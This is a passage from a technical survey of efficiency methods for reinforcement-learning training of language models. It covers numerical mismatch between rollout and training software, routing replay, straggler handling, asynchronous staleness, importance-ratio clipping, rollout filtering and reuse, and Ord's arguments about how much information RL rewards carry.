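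This comparison measured only time, but changing the chip shouldn't affect final quality except through rounding. The full RollArt system ran each step 1.31 to 2.05 times as fast as three other designs. It also reorganises how rollouts, scoring and training overlap, so these speedups are weak evidence about the effect of chip choice alone.

The next table compares the methods by applying Amdahl's law to each generation speedup. It uses a generation share of 65% for every method, close to what Iso and colleagues measured for the base model.

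| Change | Model | GPUs | Generation speedup | Step speedup at a 65% share | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained drafter | Qwen3-8B | 32 GB200 | 1.5–1.8 | 1.3–1.4 | Same accuracy curve |
| Drafts from earlier attempts (SRT) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Not stated | 1.4–2.1 | 1.2–1.5 | Same sampling distribution; accuracy not measured |
| 8-bit rollouts | Qwen3-8B | 8 H100-class | 1.1–1.2 | 1.06–1.12 | Same with correction, worse without |
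| 8-bit rollouts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 H100-class | 1.3–1.5 | 1.2–1.3 | Same, both runs corrected |
| H800 instead of H20, many turns | Qwen3-8B | 2 against 6 | 1.02–1.9 | 1.01–1.4 | Not measured |
| H20 instead of H800, long reasoning | Qwen3-8B | 6 against 2 | 1.3–2.0 | 1.2–1.5 | Not measured |

The rows can't be multiplied together, because speculation relies on spare arithmetic capacity, which larger batches use up, and the chips with the most spare memory speed have the least spare arithmetic capacity. Generation's share of step time also varies with the task. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on software engineering tasks, generation took only 54% of a successful step, so doubling its speed would make the step less than 1.4 times faster.

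### When rollout and training software disagree

The rollout software and the training software can compute different probabilities from identical weights. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The two programs group the work differently and use different routines and often different number formats. The small errors then pass through dozens of layers.

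Suppose the rollout software records a probability of 0.20 for a token, and the training software computes 0.25 before any update. The policy update uses the ratio of the current probability to the recorded one, which should start at 1 but here starts at 1.25. With a common setting, the method stops rewarding increases once the ratio passes 1.2. If the token belongs to a successful attempt, the update therefore gives no incentive to raise its probability, as though training had already raised it enough.

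Some trainers avoid this by recomputing the old probabilities, so the ratio starts at 1. But the sampled tokens still came from a slightly different policy, and the update doesn't correct for the difference. If a token's true probability is 0.1% but the rollout software samples it 1% of the time, it appears ten times too often in the training data.

The standard measure in the logs is the mismatch KL. For each sampled token, the trainer subtracts its own log-probability from the one recorded during generation, then averages over many tokens:

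$$D = \operatorname{mean}\big(\log p_{\text{rollout}} - \log p_{\text{training}}\big)$$

D would be 0 if both programs agreed perfectly. Qiu and colleagues saw it reach about 0.004 early in one run of the 30-billion model. If that is an average per token, it adds up to 40 over a 10,000-token rollout, so the ratio between the two programs' probabilities for the whole text is typically around e⁴⁰. This is why trainers usually correct one token at a time and cap the ratio.

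The trend in D is at least as informative as its size. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the dense 8-billion-parameter model had a higher D with 8-bit rollouts than with 16-bit ones, but D stayed steady. For the mixture-of-experts model, D rose throughout training, even with 16-bit rollouts. Accuracy still held up with the correction in place, so a rising D is a warning that needs checking against reward and accuracy. Developers must compute both probabilities from the same version of the weights. Otherwise, D also includes the effect of staleness, and an asynchronous system with no numerical error would appear to have one.

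### Routing replay for mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding because their routers either pick an expert or skip it. A router is a small layer that scores the experts for each token and picks the top few. If two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the token then passes through different weights. Each mixture-of-experts layer routes tokens separately, so if rounding changed 0.1% of the choices in a model with 26 such layers, about 2.6% of tokens would be routed differently in at least one layer.

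Routing replay removes this source of disagreement. The rollout software records which experts it picked for every token at every layer, and the trainer uses the same experts when it processes the rollout. The original method, from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), replays only the choice of experts. The trainer still computes how heavily to weight each one, so the router can keep learning.

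Replay adds a manageable amount of data. The Instella-MoE model of Liu and colleagues has 26 expert layers and picks 6 of 64 experts in each, so each token needs 156 bytes, one for each chosen expert. A full step of 512 rollouts at the maximum length of 16,384 tokens would produce about 1.3 gigabytes. Liu and colleagues used replay in training and added capped ratios to deal with the remaining rounding differences. Replay alone can't remove those, because the same expert still gives slightly different outputs in the two programs.

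Researchers disagree about how much replay helps. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable. In *Relax* (2026), replay cut the gap in log-probabilities by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the reward curve was the same with and without it. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that neither of two replay variants improved stability satisfactorily.

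The number of experts per token might explain some of this. The ZAYA1 report describes a design that sends each token to a single expert, so one flip replaces the entire expert computation at that layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses several experts per token, and a flip usually swaps only one of them. Qiu and colleagues trained that model successfully with capped ratios and no replay. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the runs differed in other ways.

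Replay has a separate problem when rollouts are stale. If the policy has changed since generation, different experts may now be the better choice, but replay forces the router back to the old ones. *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows that this changes the training gradient from the one the current routing would give. The paper instead keeps the current routing and drops the rollouts whose routes have changed most. Combined with capped ratios, this improved validation results and stability, but it discards rollouts that the developer has already paid to generate.

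RadixArk, whose Miles software offers replay as an option, says it may have only limited effect in asynchronous training, where staleness adds to the mismatch, and that it does nothing for dense models. For a synchronous mixture-of-experts run, the way to find out whether replay helps that takes the least compute is to train briefly with and without it and compare the mismatch, the reward and the step time.

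## Keeping processors busy when rollouts differ in length

Faster decoding helps only while a GPU has rollouts to decode. In lockstep training, the policy update waits for every rollout in the batch. A few rollouts run far longer than the rest, so most of the GPUs end up nearly idle.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Garg and Li (2025) measured the delay at Applied Compute, a company that trains specialized models for businesses. They asked a Qwen model with 30 billion weights for 32 answers to each of 40 arithmetic problems. About 99% of the 1,280 answers finished within 40 seconds. The last 1%, about 13 slow attempts known as stragglers, took another 80 seconds, which tripled the wait.

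Large batches make a long wait almost certain. If 1% of rollouts run very long, a batch of 8 has about an 8% chance of containing one, and a batch of 512 has about a 99% chance.

### Why the longest attempt sets the pace

*TAILROLL* is a system for moving and stopping slow attempts, by the first two authors of the survey of 80 rollout methods and others. In that paper, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, measure the waste with a bubble ratio. With E engines (an engine is one running copy of the model, on one or more processors), it is

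$$\beta = 1 - \frac{\text{total busy time of all engines}}{E \times \text{length of the rollout phase}}$$

Idle time ranged from 17% to 57% across the workloads. These figures understate the waste, because an engine counts as busy even when it is decoding only one attempt. With 256 attempts in progress, each ran at half the speed it would have alone, so the engine generated about 128 times as many tokens per second as it would with one attempt.

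A rollout phase takes at least as long as its longest attempt, and at least as long as the total work divided by the number of engines. In every workload tested, the longest attempt set the higher of these two limits, and the median step finished within 1.4% of it. Giving the program that assigns attempts to engines the exact length of every answer in advance changed the phase's duration by no more than 0.2% compared with round-robin assignment. Knowing the lengths therefore helps little if it only changes which GPU gets which attempt. To save time, the developer has to change which attempts the update waits for.

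A partial exception is that moving other attempts off its engine can speed up the longest attempt, because an engine decodes each attempt more slowly when it has many in progress. On competition maths problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens, moving attempts between engines cut the rollout phase from 645 to 565 seconds. On two workloads with short answers, it more than halved the bubble ratio but cut the time by at most about 1%.

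### Putting the slow problems in one batch

The mildest change keeps lockstep training and alters the order of the problems. Some schedulers, including SortedRL, estimate lengths beforehand. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, let the problems sort themselves instead. (Several of these researchers also worked on RollArt, the comparison of H20 and H800 chips.)

In most steps, RollPacker starts 25% more problems than the batch needs and 25% more attempts at each. It keeps the first to finish and puts any problem that doesn't finish in time into a queue. Once the queue holds a full batch, RollPacker runs those problems together in a long round, without stopping any attempt early. In one code-training run, every fifth step was a long round, and the longest answer in the other four was up to 8.9 times shorter than before.

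This made training 1.48 times faster. Rollouts took 66% of a step on that task, so by Amdahl's law they must have become about twice as fast. The full system trained models with 7 to 32 billion weights 2.03 to 2.56 times faster than veRL, a common open-source training program, but part of that gain comes from changing how scoring and updates overlap with generation.

Every rollout still comes from the current policy. RollPacker changes the order of the problems and, slightly, the mix of attempts, although Gao and colleagues argue that it changes only the order of the training data. For a group of 8, it starts 10 attempts and drops the slowest 2, so a problem that finishes in a short round contributes shorter answers than the policy would normally give. Their accuracy curves were nearly identical to those of ordinary lockstep training, which suggests that the effect is small at this setting.

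### Stopping early and resuming later

A partial rollout is an attempt that the software interrupts and continues in a later step. Moonshot AI used partial rollouts for its Kimi k1.5 model. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts twice as many attempts as the update needs, so if it needs 256, it starts 512, stops when 256 have finished, and stores the unfinished text. The next step resumes the unfinished attempts before it starts new ones. The GPUs have to prefill the stored text again, but on the hardware in the *TAILROLL* tests, prefill was about ten times faster per token than decoding, so resuming an attempt at 5,000 tokens takes about as much GPU time as writing 500.

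On eight GPUs, rollout throughput rose by 24–50% under GRPO and by 9–14% under DAPO. The largest gain was for Qwen3-8B on the DeepMath problems, from 7,756 to 11,594 tokens per second.

About 40% of the tokens in a step now came from attempts that an older policy had started, though no attempt spanned more than five versions of the policy. Zhou and colleagues report that final accuracy rose by 2.1 points on average over twelve comparisons, and suggest that slightly old data may help. Two of the twelve gained 8.2 and 12.8 points, and the other ten gained 0.4 on average. Several of their ordinary runs also failed late in training, when answers suddenly grew longer until every attempt hit the length cap, and such failures lower the baseline. The results are good evidence that partial rollouts don't reduce accuracy at this scale, but only weak evidence that they improve it.

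*TAILROLL* goes further and permanently abandons some stragglers. It stops an attempt once the other three attempts in its group of four have finished, provided the attempt is among the last few holding up the step. The number stopped is capped at 5% of the step's peak number of attempts, and the trainer leaves their unfinished text out of the update. On the competition problems, this cut the rollout phase from 565 seconds to 493. The paper's largest saving, 34% with a cap of 16,000 tokens, is less reliable because the engines in that run differed in speed by a factor of 1.6, above the researchers' limit of 1.3 for a fair comparison.

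### Generating and training at the same time

Some systems, such as StreamRL, train on the previous step's rollouts while generating the next ones, so the data are one update old. Fully asynchronous training removes these steps. The generating GPUs add finished rollouts to a queue, and the training GPUs draw from it. Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced the idea for language models in 2024, in work on asynchronous training from human preferences. AReaL and Meta's LlamaRL applied it to large-scale reinforcement learning in 2025.

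New weights usually go to the generating GPUs while attempts are in progress, so an attempt that starts under version 10 of the policy may end under version 12. The trainer needs a record of which version generated each token.

The published speedups are large but vary a good deal.

| Source | Test | Lockstep | Asynchronous | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 12,000 updates, 1.5 billion weights, 16 GPUs | 164.77 hours | 68.55 hours | 2.4 |
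| Li and colleagues | One update, 6 GPUs | 97.0 seconds | 26.2 seconds | 3.7 |
| Garg and Li | Simulation with the best split of GPUs | | | 1.6 |

The first row comes from *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes NVIDIA's small open-source training program Molt. Training asynchronously instead of in lockstep reduced GPU-hours from about 2,640 to 1,100. At 6,000 updates, halfway through, accuracy averaged over five maths benchmarks was 48.80% for the asynchronous run and 48.91% for the lockstep one. The second row comes from *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study discussed further below.

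Overlapping generation and training saves money only by removing idle time. If the same GPUs switched between the two phases, with no stragglers, they would already be busy throughout, and overlap would save nothing. The savings therefore depend on the baseline. Hu and colleagues describe lockstep training as two groups of GPUs that take turns sitting idle, which is a more wasteful baseline than having all GPUs do both jobs.

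Asynchronous training also doesn't guarantee that the generating GPUs stay busy. In the *TAILROLL* tests, the bubble ratio rose from 17% in lockstep to 22% when rollouts could be one update old and 27% when they could be two. The software, built on AReaL, assigned rollouts to engines in rotation and left them there. Allowing older rollouts let more run at once, and these piled up on some engines while others ran out of work.

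Lockstep training, in which every update waits for its slowest rollout, is barely practical for long agent tasks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week reinforcement learning campaign on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, for a model with 501 billion weights, 23 billion of them active. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and 2% took more than an hour. About one update in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours. With lockstep training, those updates alone would have limited a four-week run to about 560 updates.

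### What sets staleness

Asynchronous training pays for its speed in staleness. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, another study from Applied Compute, derive a formula for the average. When generation is the slower side, it is

$$\text{staleness} \approx \frac{C\,M}{B} + \rho$$

C is the number of attempts in progress at once, and B is the number of rollouts per update. M is the average length of the longest attempt in a group divided by the average length of all attempts, so it measures how uneven the lengths are. ρ is generation speed divided by training speed, both in tokens per second, and is below 1 here.

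The first term is the number of updates that happen while the GPUs generate a group. A group takes as long as its longest attempt, and the time between updates is the time the GPUs need to generate B attempts, C at a time. The second term is the number of updates that happen while rollouts wait in the queue. While the trainer works on one batch, a fraction ρ of the next batch arrives, and those rollouts are one update older by the time the trainer uses them.

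One of their runs had 120 attempts in progress, 240 rollouts per update, M = 1.42 and ρ = 0.63. The formula gives 0.71 + 0.63 = 1.34 updates, and they measured 1.26. Across six runs with Qwen3-8B, the error was at most 0.27.

The average length of an attempt doesn't appear in the formula, because longer attempts slow generation and training equally. The runs support this. Staleness was 1.85 for problems with answers of about 11,300 tokens and M = 1.29, and 2.37 for problems with answers of 6,700 tokens and a higher M of 1.68. Waiting for tools during an episode, however, lengthens an attempt without adding work for the trainer, so it should raise staleness.

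The same study shows what each way of lowering staleness costs in speed:

| Setting | Staleness | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rollouts per update | 3.03 | 72 |
| 120 rollouts per update | 1.92 | 137 |
| 240 rollouts per update | 1.26 | 270 |
| 120 rollouts per update, twice as many attempts at once | 3.15 | 106 |
| Training slower than generation, queue holds one batch | 2.01 | 143 |
| Training slower than generation, queue holds two batches | 3.09 | 141 |

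The time per rollout is nearly the same in the first three rows, but a model rarely learns four times as much from four times as many rollouts. The choice between the last two rows is easier, since the longer queue added a full update of staleness and saved about a second. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a queue of one batch and slightly too few generating GPUs rather than slightly too many. The exception is a job where generation needs less than half as much compute as training, which is unusual for long outputs.

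Developers set very different limits on how far rollouts may lag behind the trainer. NVIDIA kept rollouts for Nemotron 3 Super within one update. *DORA* (2026) describes a system tested with a window of three policy versions. *Laminar* (2025) sets no limit and reports that fewer than three updates typically pass while a rollout is being written. Beam's tokens were five versions behind on average.

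A strict limit on how many updates can happen during an attempt brings back some of the waiting. Garg and Li explain that if the limit is two and an attempt is still running after two updates, the trainer has to delay the next update until the attempt ends.

### Importance ratios over long outputs

A stale rollout was sampled from an older version of the policy being trained. The trainer can correct for this by weighting each token by its importance ratio, which is the token's current probability divided by the probability recorded when it was sampled. Suppose the old policy gave each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the new one gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The trainer multiplies their contributions by 1.6 and 0.4. Each token makes up half of the old data, so their weighted shares are 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as under the new policy.

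A rollout's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. The correction is still right on average, but the weights of individual rollouts soon differ widely. Ten tokens with a ratio of 1.6 give a weight of 110, and ten with a ratio of 0.4 give 0.0001. Garg and Li describe this as the main trade-off in asynchronous training, since greater staleness makes the ratios more variable and can make learning diverge.

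Real policies change much less between updates than in this example. Reflection reports a median gap of D = 0.00022 per token between the policy that wrote Beam's rollouts and the one being trained, measured in the same way as the mismatch KL. About 40% of that gap was present immediately after a restart, when the weights were identical, so that part comes from numerical mismatch rather than staleness.

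Even a gap this small adds up. If the tokens' log-ratios are small and independent, their variance is about 2D each, and the log of the ratio for T tokens has a mean of −TD and a variance of 2TD. A standard measure of how many equally weighted rollouts would be as informative as n unequally weighted ones then gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,e^{-2TD}$$

| Tokens in each rollout | Typical ratio for the whole rollout | Effective number out of 512 |
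|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 490 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 330 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 6 |
| 30,000 | 0.001 | About 1 |

When rollouts are 10,000 tokens long, 512 of them carry about as much information as 6, and at 30,000 tokens a single rollout dominates the update. These figures assume independence, but a change in one part of an answer often goes with changes elsewhere, so they show the trend and not what Reflection's run would have given.

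### Clipping and masking

Trainers avoid the problem by weighting each token with its own ratio, as they do to correct for rounding in 8-bit rollouts. With Beam's gap, the variance of a single token's log-ratio is about 0.0004, which is harmless. The correction is incomplete because the older policy also generated the text before the token.

A few tokens still have extreme ratios. Suppose 999 of 1,000 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 100. The average squared ratio, which indicates how noisy the update will be, is then about 11, and nearly all of it comes from that one token. Clipping, also called truncation, caps the ratio, and a cap of 2 lowers the average to 1.003. Masking drops the token from the update, which lowers the average to 1.

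Capping or dropping tokens with large ratios makes the update steadier but slightly wrong. The old policy rarely wrote a token with a ratio of 100, so each occurrence has to stand in for many that the new policy would write. Reducing or removing its weight means that the model learns too little from behaviour that has recently become more likely.

Methods differ mainly in how they limit extreme ratios, and Li and colleagues review several. CISPO caps each token's ratio. GSPO adjusts the whole rollout's ratio for length before capping it, which turns a ratio of 0.11 into 0.9998 for a 10,000-token rollout. M2PO masks the most extreme tokens until the batch's average squared ratio falls below a threshold. Molt weights each token by its ratio and also removes whole sequences whose recorded and current probabilities differ too much.

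In the same study, M2PO recovered much of the score lost with asynchronous training. On single-answer maths problems, the average score was 41.1% for lockstep training, 36.3% for plain asynchronous training and 38.8% with M2PO. On problems where the model could run code over several turns, the three scores were 45.1%, 29.2% and 39.1%.

### How much staleness learning tolerates

Li and colleagues also ran the clearest controlled test. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems for 400 updates and limited how many updates old a rollout could be. Learning was slower at first when the limit was looser, most clearly at eight updates.

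They separated the staleness that builds up while the model writes a rollout from the staleness that builds up while the finished rollout waits in the queue. Staleness from the queue grew steadily in runs where generation outpaced training. Their method, PACE, rejects more rollouts as the queue grows beyond a target size. It ranks rollouts by the number of updates that passed while they were in the queue, plus a discounted count of the updates that passed while they were being written. The discount is large if the current policy gives the early part of the rollout nearly the same probabilities as the old policy did.

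PACE scored 41.3% on the single-answer problems and 47.9% on the code-running ones, at least as high as lockstep training. Ranking by writing time alone scored 36.2% on the single-answer problems, no better than not filtering. This suggests that time in the queue is the most damaging part of staleness, and a developer can remove it without PACE by moving GPUs from generation to training. PACE is for cases where the GPU allocation is fixed, and it discards rollouts the developer has already paid to generate.

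PACE reached the lockstep score with 47% less GPU time, although its updates took about 71% less time (28 seconds compared with 97). The two savings aren't quite comparable, because the timings come from six GPUs and the 8-billion-parameter model's asynchronous runs used sixteen, but they show why the GPU time needed to reach a target score is a better measure than time per update. Each score is also the best from the first 300 updates, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

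Other tests found less harm. Hu and colleagues report that further runs of the 1.5-billion model stayed stable for 20,000 updates at lags of 2 and 8. They also trained a 30-billion model to use a Python tool at a lag of about eight, and its average accuracy rose from 46% to 66% over 1,450 updates. Without a lockstep run for comparison, this result shows that such a model can learn from stale rollouts but not how much the lag hurt training.

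*DORA* reports that fresh rollouts succeeded 58.9% of the time and those one update old 55.6%, but that the gap vanished among problems of similar difficulty. This is less convincing than it sounds because the comparison sorts problems into difficulty levels by success rate, the same quantity it then compares. A stronger argument is that the policy's success rate was rising by about 0.11 percentage points per update, so a rollout three updates old should be at most 0.34 points less likely to succeed. But similar success rates don't show that updates based on old rollouts are as good, which only training runs can test.

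For maths problems and models of up to 30 billion weights, training on rollouts one or two updates old seems to do almost no harm. About eight updates seems workable with clipping or masking, though early learning suffers somewhat. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* reports that GRPO tolerates much older data, which is relevant to deliberately reusing old rollouts. For long agent tasks, the evidence is mostly that large runs such as Beam's kept improving, with no lockstep run for comparison.

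### Limits on age remove the long attempts

In *DORA*'s data, the stale rollouts were 47% longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens compared with 1,015. Long rollouts take more time to generate, so more model updates happen before they finish. A rule that discards rollouts above a certain age therefore discards mostly long ones, which tend to be attempts at harder problems.

Dong and colleagues simulated two rules for discarding rollouts of very uneven lengths. One discarded rollouts older than a set number of updates. The other had no age limit and dropped the rollout that had been in the queue longest when the queue was full.

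| Rule | Average length written | Average length used in training | Longest attempt used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard if more than 1 update old | 1,354 | 897 | 5,430 |
| Discard if more than 2 updates old | 1,359 | 962 | 6,388 |
| Discard if more than 4 updates old | 1,351 | 1,077 | 9,572 |
| Drop the oldest when the queue is full (one batch) | 1,349 | 1,344 | 12,080 |

The strictest age limit cut the average length of rollouts in the training data by a third and removed every rollout longer than 5,430 tokens, although the policy generated some longer than 12,000. The queue rule caused almost no bias, because a rollout's place in the queue depends on when it finished, not on how long it took to generate.

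Other ways of handling stragglers carry a similar risk. Reflection set time limits that varied by task and discarded rollouts that exceeded them. *TAILROLL* cuts off the longest attempts, though the reward stayed comparable over 300 updates. APRIL avoids most of the problem by finishing the rollouts it interrupts. A developer can check any of these systems by logging the lengths of all the policy's attempts and of those that reach the trainer.

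## Getting more learning from each rollout

Busy GPUs can still generate many rollouts that have no effect on the policy. In GRPO, this happens with every degenerate group, where all the attempts get the same reward. Researchers have tried to avoid such groups and get more learning from the remaining rollouts. Some of their methods reduce generation, while others only shorten the policy update.

### How often a group gives no signal

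If the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the G attempts are independent, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is

$$P = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Dividing G by 1 − P gives the average number of attempts the GPUs must generate to get one group with mixed results. For groups of 8:

| Success rate | Groups with no signal | Attempts per group with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8.1 |
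| 75% or 25% | 10% | 8.9 |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 14 |
| 95% or 5% | 66% | 24 |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 104 |

In the earlier cost example, the model with 32 billion active weights took 1.5 GPU-hours to generate 512 rollouts. At that rate, generating a useful group takes about 1.4 GPU-minutes at a 50% success rate and 18 at 1%. Larger groups don't reduce the compute needed per useful group. With 64 attempts at a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, only 53% of groups give no signal, but each useful group takes 135 attempts.

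DAPO deals with the problem through dynamic sampling. It generates attempts at more problems than the update needs, discards each group whose attempts all receive the same reward, and continues until the batch is full. Gholipour and colleagues point out that this takes more compute as training goes on, because the policy gets every attempt right on more and more of the problems.

The compute saved by discarding useless groups depends heavily on how early they are identified. If half the groups give no signal and generation takes two thirds of the GPU-hours, dropping those groups after scoring saves half of the update, or 17% of the total, while skipping them before generation saves 50%.

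### Skipping problems before generation

A trainer can skip a problem only if it can predict the result. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that problems that give no signal in one epoch usually give none in the next few. Their method, GRESO, uses each problem's past rewards to decide whether to skip it, and keeps updating its estimates in case the policy has changed. Gholipour and colleagues list rollouts 2.4 times faster and training 2.0 times faster, with up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts and final scores of 61.5 against 61.3.

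*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) describes MoPPS, which keeps a Bayesian estimate of each problem's difficulty and updates it as rewards arrive. On maths, planning and geometry tasks, it used 75–79% fewer rollouts, but training was only 1.8 times faster. By Amdahl's law, the two figures are consistent if generation took 56–59% of the original training time and the skipped rollouts were about as long as the others.

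A third method, KGPS, also models how fast its own estimates go out of date, and needed 83% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling. Dynamic sampling uses many rollouts because it generates replacements for groups that give no signal. If it has to try three problems to find one useful group, a perfect filter saves 67% of its rollouts. The same filter saves no rollouts per step compared with plain GRPO, which never generates replacements, but the run should need fewer steps because every group in the update gives a signal.

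Filters based on past rewards have no data to use in the first epoch. Jiang and colleagues found that the policy learns most in this epoch, which produced around 80% of the final improvement for their models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Their method, VIGOR, makes a few attempts at each problem, measures how much the rewards vary, and uses the rest of the step's budget on the problems with the most variation.

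For example, a trainer could start 64 problems with four attempts each, then run two more rounds, each time keeping half the problems and doubling the attempts per problem. Each round generates 256 rollouts, so the total is 768, the same as 12 attempts at every problem. But the 16 problems that remain in the final round get 28 attempts each, while the 32 dropped after the first round get only four.

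VIGOR reached a target maths score with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts than GRPO and two other methods, including GRESO. On coding problems, it matched GRPO's final pass rate with 1.49 times fewer rollouts. Jiang and colleagues also derive a theoretical speedup, but it assumes that a few problems have enormous reward variance, and the variance can't exceed 1 when rewards are +1 and −1. Even with enormous variances, the formula gives a speedup of at most 1.33 for the schedule above, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

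Using fewer rollouts may not save time in the same proportion, because in lockstep training each of the three rounds has to wait for its slowest attempt. Jiang and colleagues argue that splitting the work has no penalty if batches are large enough, but they measured this on a small model.

All these methods also change what the policy practises. A problem with a 1% success rate fails all four first-round attempts 96% of the time, so VIGOR nearly always gives the hardest problems the fewest attempts. If a filter removes problems permanently, the policy may also get worse at them later without anyone noticing. The published tests provide little evidence about agent training, since only 6 of the 29 methods in the survey that report better learning were tried on tasks with several turns. In such tasks, partial credit can make the rewards in a group differ even when no attempt has fully succeeded,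 so a filter tuned on pass-or-fail maths problems may not transfer.

### Choosing among finished rollouts

A trainer can also generate a large batch and update the policy on only part of it. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) describes PODS, which picks the subset of rollouts whose rewards vary most. The GPUs must generate every rollout before PODS can choose among them, so the method saves only update time. If generation takes two thirds of a step, even eliminating the update time would make the step only 1.5 times faster.

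According to Gholipour and colleagues, PODS reached peak accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. If its generation share was near two thirds, part of the gain must have come from the policy learning more per step. They warn that choosing rollouts by reward can also bias the update, because the selected rollouts no longer represent what the policy usually generates.

### Using old rollouts again

Reusing stored rollouts reduces generation, but they become stale as the policy changes. POPO replaces groups that give no learning signal with older groups that did, and corrects for the change in the policy. It matched oversampling methods with about 30% as many rollouts. Rollout Replay used half old and half new rollouts, with none more than 10 steps old, and improved a 4-billion-parameter model by 4.35 percentage points with the same number of new rollouts.

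The method in *Prompt replay* (2026) avoids staleness by storing problems but not answers. It keeps a buffer of problems that gave a strong signal and later generates new answers to them, mixed with answers to problems it hasn't tried. This cuts the number of rollouts, but less than storing the answers would.

An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits on reuse most clearly. They saved every rollout from a 1,000-step run, then trained the starting model again on the saved rollouts in the same order. Accuracy on a maths test fell to nearly zero by step 100. With capped importance ratios, the repeated run kept up with the original until about step 600 and then dropped sharply.

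They attribute the collapse to how the update compares each reward with an average. The term from subtracting the average cancels out on fresh rollouts, but on old ones it pushes the model away from the policy that generated them. Any small numerical difference between the two runs therefore grows with each update.

Sheng and colleagues then ignored the rewards and trained the starting model to predict all the saved text, including wrong answers. With one update per batch, the new model scored within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original run on average across four benchmarks. Training repeatedly on only the last batch, 0.1% of all the rollouts, brought a model with 1.7 billion weights to within one point of the final result on each of three benchmarks. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to get within one point.

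The first 999 steps improved the policy that wrote the last batch, so the first run is no cheaper. But a developer who has saved the rollouts can reproduce the result without generating any more. The developer can also use them to train a different model or to combine several specialist models into one.

| Method | Effect on generation | Effect on policy updates |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | More rollouts per step | Only useful groups |
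| Filtering (GRESO, MoPPS) | Fewer rollouts | Little change, if the trainer already dropped useless groups |
| Progressive allocation (VIGOR) | Same per step, fewer steps | Same per step, fewer steps |
| Choosing finished rollouts (PODS) | No saving per step | Less work |
| Old rollouts in place of new ones (POPO) | Fewer rollouts | No saving, since the trainer processes old rollouts too |
| Predicting saved text | None after the first run | Fewer updates if the last batches are enough |

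### How much a reward can teach

Even a useful group may carry very little information for the number of tokens it uses. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that late in pretraining each new token gives the model about 3 bits of information that it couldn't have predicted. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit for the whole attempt, and only when the success rate is 50%. The limit falls to 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%.

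If an attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the reward therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to 0.000001 bits per token. He concludes that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of training than pretraining does.

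The 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run provided at most 5.3 million bits of information about which answers were correct, or about 0.7 megabytes. Pretraining provided roughly 8 million times as much, assuming 3 bits per token. Yet the model's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a score will improve.

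A likely reason is that the pretrained model could already sometimes write correct solutions, so the rewards only had to make it do so more often. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this view with evidence that only a small fraction of token positions in a rollout carry a useful signal.

Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits and that some bits are worth much more than others. His best guess is that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at the tasks it trains on but improves it much less elsewhere. The R1-Zero result is consistent with this idea but doesn't confirm it, because the training included plenty of maths.

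The argument is stronger when applied to the length of attempts. With pass-or-fail rewards, attempts that are ten times longer give about a tenth as many bits per GPU-hour. Partial credit raises the limit of one bit per attempt, though Ord doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Having a stronger model grade every token, as in the RadixArk run described earlier, removes the limit, but the policy learns mainly to imitate the stronger model.

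### Whether 10,000 times more training equals 100 times more inference

Ord's second argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), is based on two charts of score against compute that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In one, giving the model 100 times more compute to answer each question raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%. The gain from training was about half as large, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% by training takes four factors of ten instead of two, or 10,000 times more compute.

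He checks this against OpenAI's chart for o3, where 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88%. He also notes that o3 used about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens, as his rule predicts.

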